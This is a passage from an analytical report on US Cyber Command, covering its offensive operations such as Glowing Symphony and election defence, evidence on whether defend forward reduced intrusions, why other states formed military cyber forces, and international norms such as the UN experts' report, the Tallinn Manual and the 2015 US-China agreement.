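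President Donald Trump also replaced Obama's review procedures with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which remains classified. The administration wanted quicker decisions, and the military could now start offensive operations with apparently much less consultation. John Bolton, the national security adviser, said that the government's hands were no longer tied. In 2017, however, Trump had told an adviser who favoured cyber operations that they would get him into a war, according to a story by the journalist Bob Woodward that Valeriano and Jensen repeat.

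The last change was in strategy. In March 2018, Cyber Command argued that intruders operated continuously and below the level of war, so waiting to retaliate after a serious attack missed most of what they did. It proposed confronting them as close as possible to where their activity began. In September the Defense Department adopted this idea as "defend forward", the policy of disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, outside US networks. Defending forward can mean watching a group prepare an operation, publishing its tools or shutting down its servers. All of these require access to other people's networks, often long before an attack.

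These decisions had several causes and can't be traced to a single intrusion into military networks. Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election probably mattered most, because it was a serious foreign campaign that the threat of retaliation had not prevented. But the debate over elevating Cyber Command had begun four years before the election, and the complaints about slow approvals also came from a war in the Middle East.

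The national cyber strategy of March 2026 endorsed offensive cyber operations to deter attacks and dismantle criminal networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy*. On 12 August 2026 Trump signed a memorandum allowing vetted private companies to join operations against foreign cybercriminals. According to Fair Observer, these operations can include collecting intelligence from foreign networks and damaging systems and data. The companies work with federal law enforcement, so the memorandum does not add to Cyber Command's powers. It is partly meant to make up for the government's shortage of skilled staff. Companies worry about who would pay if they hit the wrong target.

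A new Pentagon cyber strategy was also expected that autumn. In early September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials had previewed an emphasis on offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry.

### Operation Glowing Symphony

The command's early offensive operations were mostly small raids on terrorist groups. The campaign against Islamic State was the first large test. In 2016 Rogers set up Joint Task Force ARES under Army Cyber Command to fight the group online. An order held by the National Security Archive directed the unit to develop malware and other tools to damage and destroy the group's networks, computers and mobile phones.

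At first, American operators would disable a server and Islamic State would soon open another. The command then found that the group ran much of its worldwide media operation through about ten accounts and servers. For convenience, the group's administrators used the same accounts to upload videos, share files and buy services online. Anyone who took over all of these accounts and servers at once could lock the administrators out before they could rebuild.

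This plan became Operation Glowing Symphony. The main difficulty was that the nodes were spread around the world. Cyber Command already had authority to support the fighting in Iraq and Syria, but acting elsewhere required White House approval and long negotiations with other agencies. Documents the command later released describe repeated objections and delays, some of which forced it to change the operation's design. The agencies had some reason to be careful, since the United States would be altering data on computers in countries it was not at war with. Officials had rejected a similar proposal during the agent.btz clean-up.

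Operation Glowing Symphony began one night in November 2016. Operators took control of the ten nodes, locked out key people and then spent five or six hours working through a longer list of targets. Nakasone, who commanded the task force at the time, said he could see within the first hour that the operation was succeeding. The command and its partners then harassed the group's media staff for several months. An internal review described the operation as the most complex offensive cyber operation the command had carried out.

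In early 2020 Nakasone told Congress that Islamic State now published mainly text, whereas it had once distributed elaborate videos in many languages through popular platforms. It struggled to publish in languages other than Arabic. He acknowledged that the loss of its territory had also made its online work harder. Bombing killed some of its media staff, and social media companies were removing its accounts. The operation probably damaged the group's propaganda, but the public record does not show how much of the decline it caused. Most of what is known about that night comes from the command's own documents and from participants it allowed to speak to National Public Radio.

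Carter, who had approved the Cyber Mission Force and ordered it into this campaign, was "largely disappointed" with the result. He wrote that the command "never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques", and that when it did produce something useful, the intelligence agencies tended to delay its use or try to prevent it because they wanted to keep collecting information. Lospinoso quotes him as saying that he would have understood this if the agencies had been supplying a steady stream of useful intelligence, but that they weren't. Critics of the dual-hat had predicted this conflict in 2009, and it helps explain why Carter wanted to end the arrangement.

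General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command, was much more positive. He said cyber operations had helped his ground forces by interfering with the enemy's ability to command its fighters. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition campaign, described a case in which his staff knew where the group's main command posts were but not its reserve posts. They used cyber and space capabilities to make the main posts unusable. That forced the commanders to move, which revealed the reserve posts, and the coalition bombed them. The operation took weeks to plan and gave the coalition an advantage for about a week.

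The two views conflict less than they seem to. Carter left office in January 2017, two months after Glowing Symphony began and before much of the fighting that Votel had in mind. He also wanted cyber weapons that would matter by themselves, while Votel was describing help for soldiers and aircraft. Carter did praise the efforts to counter the group's online propaganda. The evidence supports Votel's more modest claim that cyber operations could make other kinds of attack more effective.

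### Defending elections

The first public test of the new powers came during the congressional elections of November 2018. Nakasone formed the Russia Small Group, a joint team from the NSA and Cyber Command, to work with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. He later told Congress that the command had carried out offensive cyber and information operations and "imposed costs" on people planning to interfere.

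The best-known target was the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company whose staff had posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 campaign. The Washington Post reported in February 2019 that Cyber Command had cut off the company's internet access on the day of the 2018 midterm elections. The effect was temporary, but any false story published after the polls closed would have been too late to influence votes.

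The elections passed without significant foreign interference. Some American officials thought the operation had rattled its Russian targets and perhaps deterred them. But Russia may have planned less interference for congressional elections, which give an outsider no single candidate to help or damage. Social media companies and election officials were also better prepared than in 2016. Russian records might show why there was so little interference, but they are not available.

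The Russia Small Group became a larger Election Security Group, which worked on every national election from 2020 to 2024. Its later history shows how much this work depends on political support. In April 2026 Rudd told members of Congress that he did not know whether anyone had formed the group for that year's elections. About five weeks before the vote, the Pentagon ordered Cyber Command to identify and disrupt foreign interference, according to Mediafax's *Ordin fără precedent înaintea alegerilor din SUA*, which relays a CNN report. Andrew Schoka, who worked at the command during the 2020 election, objected that this kind of operation needs months of planning and is most useful well before election day.

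The 2018 team also started the command's "hunt forward" missions, in which other governments invite its specialists to search their networks for intruders. The specialists share what they find and often publish samples of the malware so that security companies can detect it elsewhere. By April 2026 the command had made more than a hundred such deployments to over 30 countries, including more than two dozen in 2025. Nakasone claimed that the missions had protected millions of systems. He offered no way to check the number, but publishing malware samples does help protect systems, because a spying tool is much less useful once antivirus programs recognise it. The missions also avoid the main legal problem with defend forward, since the owner of the network has agreed.

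### Cyber operations alongside air strikes

In 2025 and 2026 the command began working more openly with conventional forces. American operators helped stop Iran from firing surface-to-air missiles at US warplanes in 2025 by attacking a weak point to disrupt the wider system, according to unnamed sources cited in Mail.ru's *TR*, a Russian summary of an American report. Officials did not say which device the operators had attacked.

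In January 2026 the command supported the raid in which American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Trump and other officials attributed the power cuts in Caracas to a cyberattack, and reports also mention interference with radars and handheld radios. Rudd has publicly confirmed only that his staff integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" with the operation. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) notes that independent experts thought the visible physical attacks could have caused the blackout by themselves. The command very probably took part, but its responsibility for the blackout is unproven.

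Erica Lonergan, a researcher on cyber conflict, said that cyber operations were becoming a routine part of military campaigns. She also warned against assuming that methods used in Iran and Venezuela would work against China. Iran and Venezuela had much weaker defences than China, and American planners could choose when to act.

The command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025 and expected more in 2026, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). The war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, added to its workload. According to *US cyber, special Operations, central to modern war*, senators at an April hearing worried that staff were working overtime and that the pace might be unsustainable. In September, Sutton told a conference that requests for cyber operations far exceeded what the force could supply.

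This demand is evidence that commanders find cyber operations useful, but a record of results would be better evidence of the operations' value, since asking for one takes a commander little effort. The number of missions is also limited as evidence, because it covers all of the command's work, including defence, and a short routine job may count the same as months of work inside a foreign network.

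### Did intrusions fall?

Alexander told Congress in 2013 that he was confident the United States could deter major attacks by other states, and he called its offensive forces the best in the world. But he admitted that "we are not deterring the seemingly low-level harassment" of public and private sites and data. That year intruders also got into the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, a huge unclassified network. The threat of retaliation did little to deter intrusions that were each too minor to justify it.

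Defend forward was supposed to close this gap, but the largest known intrusions since 2018 suggest that it has not. In December 2020 a private security company discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates for SolarWinds network software and used it to enter several federal agencies. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Cyber Command and the NSA helped deal with the damage, but they had apparently had no warning. The intruders were inside American networks while the command was guarding the 2020 election against Russia. States rarely expect to stop all cyber espionage of this kind, but operators working inside foreign networks should have had a better chance than most of noticing the preparations.

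The Chinese campaign Volt Typhoon is more worrying for a policy meant to prevent attacks. Its operators broke into American infrastructure and kept their access, which American officials believe they intended to use for disruption in a crisis. Sutton described this as a shift from stealing information to preparing for "effects". In another campaign, Salt Typhoon, Chinese intruders broke into the networks of telephone and internet companies to collect communications data. Rudd said in 2026 that his command was still countering Chinese efforts to gain lasting access to infrastructure.

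Attacks linked to Iran rose sharply after the war began, according to technology analysts cited in The National's *FBI announces cyber strategy as Treasury 'cracks down' on China-linked criminals* (2026). The group Handala attacked the medical technology company Stryker, and in June it published data from a Californian water company. An FBI official said in September that hacking attempts showed no sign of slowing. A war would probably lead to more attacks whatever Cyber Command did, so this increase is weak evidence of how well defend forward works in peacetime.

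Supporters of the policy claim only that it hinders intrusions. Kenneth Rapuano, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in 2020 that it puts "sand in the gears" of hostile operations. An intruder who loses servers or has to replace exposed malware spends time and money that would otherwise go into new attacks. American operators also learn what their opponents are planning and can warn potential victims. The policy could therefore be useful even if intrusions increase, as long as they would have increased faster without it.

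Valeriano and Jensen doubted this from the beginning. In their data on 272 major cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, just over half were espionage. Only 11, or 4 percent, produced even a temporary political concession, and each of these also involved pressure such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats. Victims answered about a third of the operations with one of their own within a year, usually at a low level. Valeriano and Jensen concluded that cyberattacks did not deter further attacks and usually did not provoke larger ones. They feared that a policy of striking first would upset this stability, because a state that finds American operators in its networks cannot easily tell whether they are there to defend or to attack. They preferred that the United States repair weaknesses at home, share intelligence and limit offensive operations to counterattacks.

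Valeriano and Jensen's data cannot be used to test the defend forward strategy directly, because the data end two years before it began. The public record behind such data can also mislead. They describe Buckshot Yankee as American retaliation against Russia, although it was mainly a clean-up of the military's own computers. Still, their finding about concessions is a good reason to doubt that a government will stop spying because it loses some servers.

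The escalation that critics feared has not obviously happened. Schneider (2024), a political scientist at the Hoover Institution, found no evidence that cyber operations had led to violence in the war between Russia and Ukraine, where they often came after the bombing had started. She also thought the war showed that cyber operations were poor tools of coercion, and that success depended more on the ability to absorb attacks and recover. Her findings weaken the critics' warning about escalation but strengthen their case for spending more on defence.

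Warner, who generally admires the command, considers its defensive work essential but its offensive achievements "more modest". He gives it some credit for the defeat of Islamic State and for adversaries' apparent wish to keep cyber conflict below the level of war. The second claim is doubtful, because Valeriano and Jensen found the same restraint in the years before defend forward, including several when Cyber Command did not yet exist.

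Any count of intrusions is a poor measure of the policy. It includes only those that somebody has found, so a successful hunt forward mission can increase the total. Intrusions may also be found years after they began. The command keeps most of its operations secret, and success often means that something did not happen. Other things have changed since 2018 too, including the size of China's cyber forces and the quality of commercial security software. The public evidence supports the conclusion that the command can disrupt a particular group for a while, but it does not show that fewer intruders are getting into American networks.

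A more useful measure would be how long a group takes to recover after the command disrupts it. In the early raids on Islamic State, communications hubs reappeared almost as soon as a server went down. The group stayed online after Glowing Symphony, but by Nakasone's account it was still publishing less, and in fewer languages, three years later. The command has not released comparable information about its operations against Russian or Chinese intelligence services, which have more money and staff and do not have to rebuild while an army takes their territory.

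## Did other states form cyber commands because they had been attacked?

In 2018, when US Cyber Command became a full combatant command, 60 other states had military forces for operations on computer networks. Most of them seem to have formed these forces without suffering a publicly known attack in the preceding years. The size and funding of a state's military, its technical skills and probably its allies are better guides than past attacks to whether it formed a cyber force.

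### Four explanations and the dates they predict

A state may form a cyber force because its own networks were attacked. If that is the usual reason, new forces should appear within a few years of an attack, and states that have not been attacked should mostly not have one. A state may instead be responding to a rival's cyber force. If that is the usual reason, a state should form its force soon after its rival does, whether or not it has been attacked.

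If militaries copy the leading one, many should have created cyber forces after US Cyber Command opened in 2010, and many of those forces should resemble it. If states follow their allies, cyber forces should spread through alliances, with the remaining members creating theirs after several partners have.

Scholars have had similar arguments about older weapons and doctrines. In *Intellectual Property, Cyber Espionage, and Military Diffusion*, Farley (2016) repeats a standard list of three processes that spread military practices: competition, coercion and socialisation. Socialisation means that states adopt whatever they think a proper modern military should have. Farley cites research that found poor countries buy expensive weapons even when cheap ones would suit them better. Socialisation could also explain why states formed cyber commands.

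These explanations are hard to separate because the United States has the leading military, is the most powerful ally of every other NATO member, and is a rival of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. A NATO member that opened a command after 2010 could have been copying the leading military or following an ally, and the date alone is not enough to tell which.

### From seven forces to 61

The most careful count is in *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces* (Blessing, 2020), a doctoral dissertation covering the 172 United Nations members with active militaries. Blessing counts active-duty organisations with the authority to direct computer network operations. He excludes reserve and volunteer units, such as the one in Estonia's Defence League, and teams that only respond to incidents.

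Seven states already had a cyber force in 2000: the United States, Russia, China, Israel, North Korea, Greece and Thailand. Blessing groups the forces by whether they belong to a support branch, such as military intelligence or signals, belong to a single fighting service, or draw on several services, as US Cyber Command does.

| Year | Support branch | Single service | Several services | Total |
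|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2005 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2010 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 25 |
| 2015 | 30 | 5 | 13 | 48 |
| 2018 | 33 | 11 | 17 | 61 |

The 2018 figure is the latest available count. Craig's *Understanding the Proliferation of Cyber Capabilities* reports a similar rise, from five military units in 2000 to 63 in 2017. His total is slightly higher than Blessing's, even though he looked at only 95 countries, because he counts any military body tasked with operating on computer networks, while Blessing requires more evidence of authority.

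The table gives limited support to the idea that militaries copied the American command. The number of cyber forces rose by 36 between 2010 and 2018, and forces drawing on several services accounted for 15 of that increase. Some governments may have had the American example in mind, but more than half of all forces in 2018 still belonged to a support branch. Blessing concludes that states adopted the general idea of having a cyber force but decided for themselves how to organize it.

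States began forming cyber forces more quickly before the American command opened. Only three states formed them between 2000 and 2007, but 15 did so in the next three years, and the pace stayed at four or five a year after that. The change came just after the attacks on Estonia, so governments may have been reacting to an attack on another country. But Russia's war with Georgia and NATO's first cyber defence policy date from the same period. Argentina, Brazil and Peru also formed forces in 2008, though they had little reason to fear the attackers who had targeted Estonia.

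### How often did an attack come first?

For each country and year, Craig recorded whether the country created a military cyber unit and whether it had suffered a known cyber incident in the previous three years. Countries created units in 9.8 percent of the years that followed an incident (19 of 194) and in 3.1 percent of the other years (32 of 1,041). The gap is too large to be due to chance, so attacks and new units are correlated.

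Even so, 32 of the 51 new units followed no known attack. If the attacked countries had created units at the same rate as the others, they would have created about six instead of 19. Even if attacks caused that whole difference, they would account for about 13 of the 51 units, or a quarter.

That estimate is rough. Rich, well-connected countries attract more intrusions and can also more easily afford a cyber unit, so some of the 13 would probably have appeared anyway. But Craig's sample also seems to keep countries after they have created a unit, since 1,235 observations is 95 countries times 13 years. If frequently attacked countries were among the first to create units, including the later years, when they could no longer create a first one, makes the effect of attacks look smaller than it was.

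Craig's later thesis, *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain* (2020), extended the data to 194 states from 2000 to 2017 and took account of resources and rivalries. Craig concluded that resources such as programming skill and computer science research enable a state to build cyber capabilities, while outside threats and rivalries give it the motive. He also found that, among rival states, greater capabilities were associated with more cyber attacks rather than deterring them. Attacks may encourage states to build cyber forces, and those forces may then lead to more attacks.

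A survival model is better suited to questions of timing. Medical researchers use such models to study how long patients live after a treatment. Here the model tracks each country from a starting date until it forms a cyber force or the data end. Whenever a country forms one, the model compares it with all the countries that still have none. The model estimates a hazard ratio for each characteristic. A ratio of 1.25 means that, among countries without a cyber force, those with more of that characteristic are 25 percent more likely to form one at any given time. If four in a hundred comparable countries would form one in a year, five in a hundred would do so at the higher rate.

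Kostyuk and Sidorova (2024), in *Role of International Organizations and Formal Alliances in the Global Diffusion*, used a survival model to study when 160 countries adopted their first national cybersecurity strategies between 1999 and 2018. Past attacks had no clear effect on adoption (hazard ratio 1.03, margin of error 0.93 to 1.15). Countries tended to adopt a strategy sooner if more of their allies already had one (hazard ratio 1.25, margin of error 1.06 to 1.47) or if they belonged to more international organisations (hazard ratio 1.33). Each ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between countries.

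These results weaken the case that attacks led states to form cyber commands, but less than they seem to. The margins of error for attacks and allies overlap, so the data do not firmly establish that allies mattered more. The measure of attacks includes only large campaigns that became public. A national strategy is also a plan for the whole government, and many countries have adopted one without giving their armed forces new duties.

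This kind of model also cannot detect the effect of an event that alarms every country at once, because it compares countries with one another at the same moment. If the 2007 attacks on Estonia made every government somewhat more likely to act in 2008, the comparison would not show it. The surge after 2007 therefore remains unexplained, and these studies neither confirm nor rule out that the attacks contributed to it.

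### Resources and allies

Blessing's own survival models cover 155 countries and 54 first cyber forces. Larger militaries, higher spending per soldier, greater technical capacity and democracy all went with earlier adoption. By his coefficients, a military with twice as many people formed its first force at a rate about 86 percent higher, and doubling the spending per soldier raised the rate by about 36 percent. (His text gives much smaller effects, apparently because he reads a ratio such as 1.088 as an increase of 1.088 percent.)

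He also simulated two democracies that differed only in the size of their militaries. After ten years the one with about 750,000 soldiers had roughly a 50 percent chance of having formed a cyber force, and the one with about 40,000 had a 5 percent chance.

Blessing found that the number and intensity of a state's armed conflicts had no clear effect on when it formed a cyber force. This does not necessarily contradict Craig's finding about threats and rivalries, because the two measured different things. Blessing's conflict data include wars against rebels, which give a government little reason to build a cyber force. He did not include cyber attacks on the state or the cyber forces of its rivals, so his models cannot rule out either as a cause.

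In *Allies and diffusion of state military cybercapacity*, which covers 2000 to 2018, Kostyuk (2024) makes the strongest argument for the role of alliances, concluding that they explain the spread of military cyber capacity more consistently than threats alone. Allies with connected networks are exposed to one another's weaknesses, so those with cyber capacity have a reason to help those without it. Their partners accept the help because it is easier than building capacity alone. Some may also worry that a stronger ally will abandon them in a conventional war if they contribute nothing.

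According to FDD's *Building Partner Capabilities for Cyber Operations* (2023), a think-tank memo, the American departments of State, Justice, Energy, Homeland Security, Treasury and Defense, as well as the intelligence agencies, run programmes that help foreign partners protect themselves and write national strategies. These programmes plausibly add to partners' defensive capacity, but they explain less about why a partner would want a force that can attack.

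Kostyuk's measure has a similar weakness. Kirisci and Haskologlu, who reused the data in *How Does Military Professionalization Affect Cyber Capacity Development?*, describe the outcome as the defence ministry taking on a new cybersecurity responsibility in a given year. A ministry can do that long before it has a command. They also offer a rival explanation, having found that states with more professional militaries were more likely to take this step.

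NATO's record fits the alliance explanation fairly well. *Preparing for Cyber Conflict* (Pernik 2018) reports that at least eight members besides the United States had created standalone cyber commands or services by December 2018. Blessing dates four of these (Germany's, Italy's, the Netherlands' and Estonia's) in their current form to 2017 or 2018, soon after NATO declared cyberspace a domain of operations.

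A CSO Online article reposted by Bournemouth University reported that three of the ten states with cyber forces in 2007 belonged to NATO, and that two-thirds of the 61 that had them by 2018 did not. If those figures are right, about 20 of the 28 NATO members with armed forces (roughly 70 percent) had a cyber force by 2018, compared with about 41 of the other 144 states (roughly 28 percent). But NATO members are also richer and more technically advanced than most countries, so membership cannot explain the whole gap. It also cannot explain the two-thirds of cyber forces that belong to states outside the alliance.

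### National cases

Germany formed its first cyber force too early for most of these explanations to apply. In 2006 it set up a department for computer network operations within its Strategic Reconnaissance Command, a year before the attacks on Estonia and four years before US Cyber Command opened. In 2017 it replaced the department with the Cyber and Information Domain Service, which ranks alongside the army, navy and air force. The United States has no such service, so Germany was not copying the American form.

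Germany's new service followed a serious incident. In the spring of 2015 intruders stole data from the German parliament's network, and later that year the defence ministry began planning the reorganisation. But the network was civilian, and the ministry presented the service as a way to bring scattered military units together. Kirisci and Haskologlu attribute the service to the professionalism of the German armed forces. The service may attack foreign networks only with parliament's approval, which other German military deployments abroad also require.

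The Netherlands decided to build an offensive cyber force before it created a command. In a 2012 strategy, the defence ministry called computer networks a fifth domain for military operations and said the forces must be able to attack as well as defend. The Defence Cyber Command opened in 2014.

The best-known Dutch incident of those years was the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to check whether a website is genuine. The government had to replace the certificates on its own sites, but a military command could have done little to prevent the break-in. The language of the Dutch strategy was close to that of American doctrine, so it seems more likely that the Dutch were copying or following an ally than reacting to an attack.

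Blessing dates Britain's military cyber force to 2013, and no single attack appears to have prompted it. The government had allocated £650 million to cyber capacity two years earlier, and in 2013 the defence secretary said that Britain would develop the ability to strike in cyberspace. Marrone and Sabatino (2021) note that Britain has publicly acknowledged having offensive capabilities that could cause physical damage. In 2020 it set up the National Cyber Force, which combines military staff with people from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. GCHQ's close partnership with the NSA makes American influence likely, but the joint force does not copy the American dual-hat arrangement.

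China had a cyber force before 2000, so it cannot have formed one to copy US Cyber Command or to respond to the incidents of 2007 and 2008. Its officers had studied how American forces used computers and communications in the 1991 Gulf War, and they saw the United States as both the likely opponent and the model. At the end of 2015, as part of President Xi Jinping's reorganisation of the military, China combined its network, electronic warfare and space units in a Strategic Support Force. It broke that force up in 2024 and created a separate Cyberspace Force. The government did not present either change as a response to an attack, and it publishes little about when these units are allowed to attack.

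South Korea and Iran, which both opened cyber commands in 2010, best support the explanation that states formed them because they had been attacked. In July 2009 attackers flooded government and commercial websites in South Korea and the United States with traffic. South Korea had already planned to open a command in 2012, and it moved the opening forward to 2010. This is an unusually clear example of attacks speeding up an existing plan, because the earlier plan and the change of date are both public. North Korea had also had a cyber force for at least a decade. Four years later South Korea was openly seeking offensive capabilities.

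Iran opened its cyber command in the year researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Craig uses Iran as his main case and argues that rivalry and technical skill together drove its cyber build-up. Most accounts attribute Stuxnet to Iran's rivals, so it is hard to separate Iran's reaction to the attack from a wider effort to keep up with them.

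### Secret units and hidden attacks

Every count depends on what governments choose to reveal. Blessing left out Pakistan, Cuba and the United Arab Emirates, among others, because he could not find enough information to classify their forces. Pakistan has an obvious rival in India, so omissions like this may make rivalry look less important than it is. Dates can also mislead, because the year in which an old unit takes on cyber operations may never become public. Israel, for example, counts as having had a force since before 2000 because it gave the job to Unit 8200, an electronic intelligence unit that dates from the 1950s.

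Some other states have announced cyber commands but may lack the capacity to use them. Blessing's count includes a Nigerian army command from 2018, but Kirisci and Haskologlu describe Nigeria as struggling to establish significant cyber capacity. They also cite a warning from Max Smeets, who studies military cyber forces, that some commands may be unable to conduct operations despite high investment.

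Help Net Security's *Offensive cyber power is spreading fast and changing global security* reports an estimate that at least 40 states were conducting cyber attacks by 2019, well below the 61 that had cyber forces a year earlier. Intelligence agencies carry out many attacks, so probably even fewer military forces have experience of attacking.

Hidden attacks make it even harder to establish why states formed commands. If a government keeps an intrusion secret and forms a command in response, the command will appear unprovoked in the data. The United States did not officially confirm the agent.btz breach until 2010. Governments with weaker defences may never detect an intrusion, but one they didn't detect can hardly have motivated them to form a command.

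Blessing's dates can also lead readers to overstate the role of attacks, because they mark when a force starts work, often years after the decision to form it. An attack during those years will look like a cause when it at most encouraged a plan already under way. South Korea's command, for example, would look like a simple response to the 2009 attacks if we knew only its opening date.

Hidden attacks would have to be very common to raise the share of new forces that followed an attack from a quarter to more than half. The evidence is strongest for the influence of resources, because Blessing and Craig, using separate data, found that technically capable states were more likely to have cyber forces. The evidence for the influence of allies is moderate. It comes mainly from data on strategies and ministry responsibilities, and from a NATO pattern that wealth partly explains.

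Being attacked probably mattered in a minority of cases. In South Korea, where the sequence of events is clearest, it changed the date on which the government created a command it had already decided to form. Rivalry is a convincing motive for South Korea, Iran and China, but the large studies have tested it only loosely. Copying other states explains the spread of the general idea better than it explains the form the forces took.

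## What limits on cyber operations did states agree in the same years?

Russia asked the United Nations to discuss the military use of computer networks in 1998, the year the Pentagon set up its first task force to defend its own networks. By 2025, UN members had agreed on eleven voluntary norms and a permanent forum to discuss them, and the United States and China had promised each other not to engage in commercial cyber theft. None of these agreements limits the size of a cyber command or prohibits governments from spying on one another.

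### From a Russian resolution to eleven norms

Russia's 1998 resolution first put the subject on the UN's agenda, according to a 2019 research paper by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague. The resolution mainly asked governments for their views, but Russia's larger aim was a treaty. The United States was then investigating the Moonlight Maze intrusions, which appeared to come from Russia, so American officials had some reason to doubt Russia's sincerity. A treaty would also have suited Russia because it expected to lose an arms race with the United States.

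Western governments' more lasting objection was that "information security", the term Russia and China used, covered what people read as well as whether their computers worked. In 2011 Russia, China and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct. Under it, governments would have promised not to spread "information weapons", and to cooperate in curbing information that undermined other countries' political stability. A government could have used the second promise against its critics abroad. According to HCSS, most UN members decided that a treaty was not viable and concentrated on norms, which are voluntary standards without legal force.

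The General Assembly gave the work to small groups of governmental experts, who needed consensus to issue a report. The group that began in 2004 failed to reach it. In July 2010, two months after US Cyber Command opened, its successor produced a short report recommending further talks and help for less developed countries. In 2013 a third group, which included experts from Russia, China and the United States, agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of computer networks.

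A fourth group, with experts from 20 states including those three and Estonia, went further and recommended eleven norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015). Under these norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts. They should not harm another state's computer emergency response teams or use their own teams for attacks. They should also answer requests for help from a country whose infrastructure is under attack, encourage people to report software flaws, and respect human rights online. Grigsby noted in *The 2015 GGE Report* that the experts had adopted norms the US government was promoting and reused a good deal of language from earlier reports.

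Under the full text of the norm on critical infrastructure, a state should avoid only damage that is "contrary to its obligations under international law", which leaves room for lawful attacks in wartime. In the report's summary, the experts leave out that condition and say simply that a state should not damage such systems. The norm also doesn't clearly cover intruders who enter a power company's network and wait without yet damaging anything, as American officials believe the Volt Typhoon group has done. The experts observed that a number of states were developing military capabilities for computer networks, but did not ask them to stop.

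### The Tallinn Manual

The agreement that international law applied to cyber operations did not settle what the law required. In 2009 the cyber defence centre in Tallinn invited a group of lawyers and other specialists to work this out for armed conflict and the use of force. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, led the project, and the *Tallinn Manual* appeared in 2013. Most of the group came from NATO countries or close partners. A somewhat wider group, which included a Chinese scholar, wrote the second edition in 2017 and added the law that applies in peacetime.

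Under the manual's central rule on this question, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. Opening a dam by computer and flooding a town would qualify, because bombing the dam would. Operations that cause no physical damage are harder to classify. For these, the manual lists factors that governments would probably consider, including how severe the effects were, how quickly and directly they followed, how far the operation intruded into protected systems, and whether armed forces took part. It gives severity the most weight, so two hours without online banking would be unlikely to qualify.

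The Tallinn Manual reports that most of its authors thought a use of force had to be particularly grave to count as an armed attack, which gives the victim a right to self-defence. The US government draws no such distinction. The authors agreed that the 2007 attacks on Estonia were not an armed attack, much as Estonia's own government had concluded. They disagreed about whether Stuxnet, which had done physical damage, was one.

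The manual is not binding. The people who wrote it acted in a personal capacity, and no government has signed it. Its influence depends on whether governments adopt its interpretations of international law, and most have not stated their views. According to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), only 37 states had published positions on how international law applies to cyberspace by October 2026. A small foreign ministry can use the manual as a starting point, but it cannot settle a dispute between governments that interpret the UN Charter differently.

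### The American and Chinese promise

In September 2015, two months after the UN published the eleven norms, President Barack Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower limit. American officials believed Chinese intruders were stealing companies' trade secrets on a massive scale. The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) records that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

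Short summaries of the promise, such as the one in Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, written for Congress, sometimes leave out that last condition. But the condition made an agreement possible, because it allowed both governments to keep spying on each other. Earlier that summer the US government had disclosed the theft of records on about 21 million people from its personnel office. Officials privately blamed China, but the promise would not forbid a similar theft. It also did not require either government to admit to changing its behaviour, since China denied stealing trade secrets and the United States said it did not spy to help its companies.

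The two governments also agreed to help with each other's investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline for disputes over requests for help. They welcomed the UN experts' report. Standing beside Xi, Obama said the question was whether action would follow the words, the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported.

### Which limits need verification?

William Lynn had doubted five years earlier that such agreements would work. He wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2010 that traditional arms control would probably fail to deter cyberattacks because attribution problems made verifying compliance "almost impossible." He argued that a computer virus, unlike a missile, generally doesn't reveal where it came from, and that identifying an attacker can take months. When attacks can't be attributed, states can break an agreement without being punished, which leaves those that comply worrying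 that their rivals are cheating.

Lynn had a reason to be pessimistic, since he was promoting a new command whose operations a treaty might have restricted, but he was probably right about treaties that limit weapons. American and Soviet inspectors could count missiles, but a cyber weapon is code that fits on a thumb drive and is easy to copy. The same program may be useful for both espionage and sabotage. A state that showed its weapons to inspectors would reveal the software flaws those weapons exploit, and the other side could then fix them. These problems would remain even if investigators could identify every attacker, so attribution is not the main obstacle to this kind of treaty.

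The agreements of 2015 mostly concern what states do, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Limit | Agreed? | What a state needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Name a contact for serious incidents | Yes, as a voluntary UN measure | A reply from the contact |
| Answer requests for help | Yes, by UN experts and in the US-Chinese understanding | Its own record of requests and replies |
| Do not unlawfully damage critical infrastructure | Yes, by UN experts | Attribution of the damage |
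| Do not steal secrets to help companies | Yes, in the US-Chinese understanding | Detection of the theft, attribution, and evidence of its purpose |
| Report software flaws | Yes, by UN experts | Knowledge of flaws that others have kept secret |
| Limit the number of cyber weapons | No | Access to other states' secret computers |

A state can tell without inspectors whether another government has answered its request. Estonia knew by the end of June 2007 that Russia would not help its prosecutors, even though it could not prove who had organised the attacks. Investigators do need to attribute attacks on infrastructure, but they can work on that after the damage is done, without watching every government's computers in advance.

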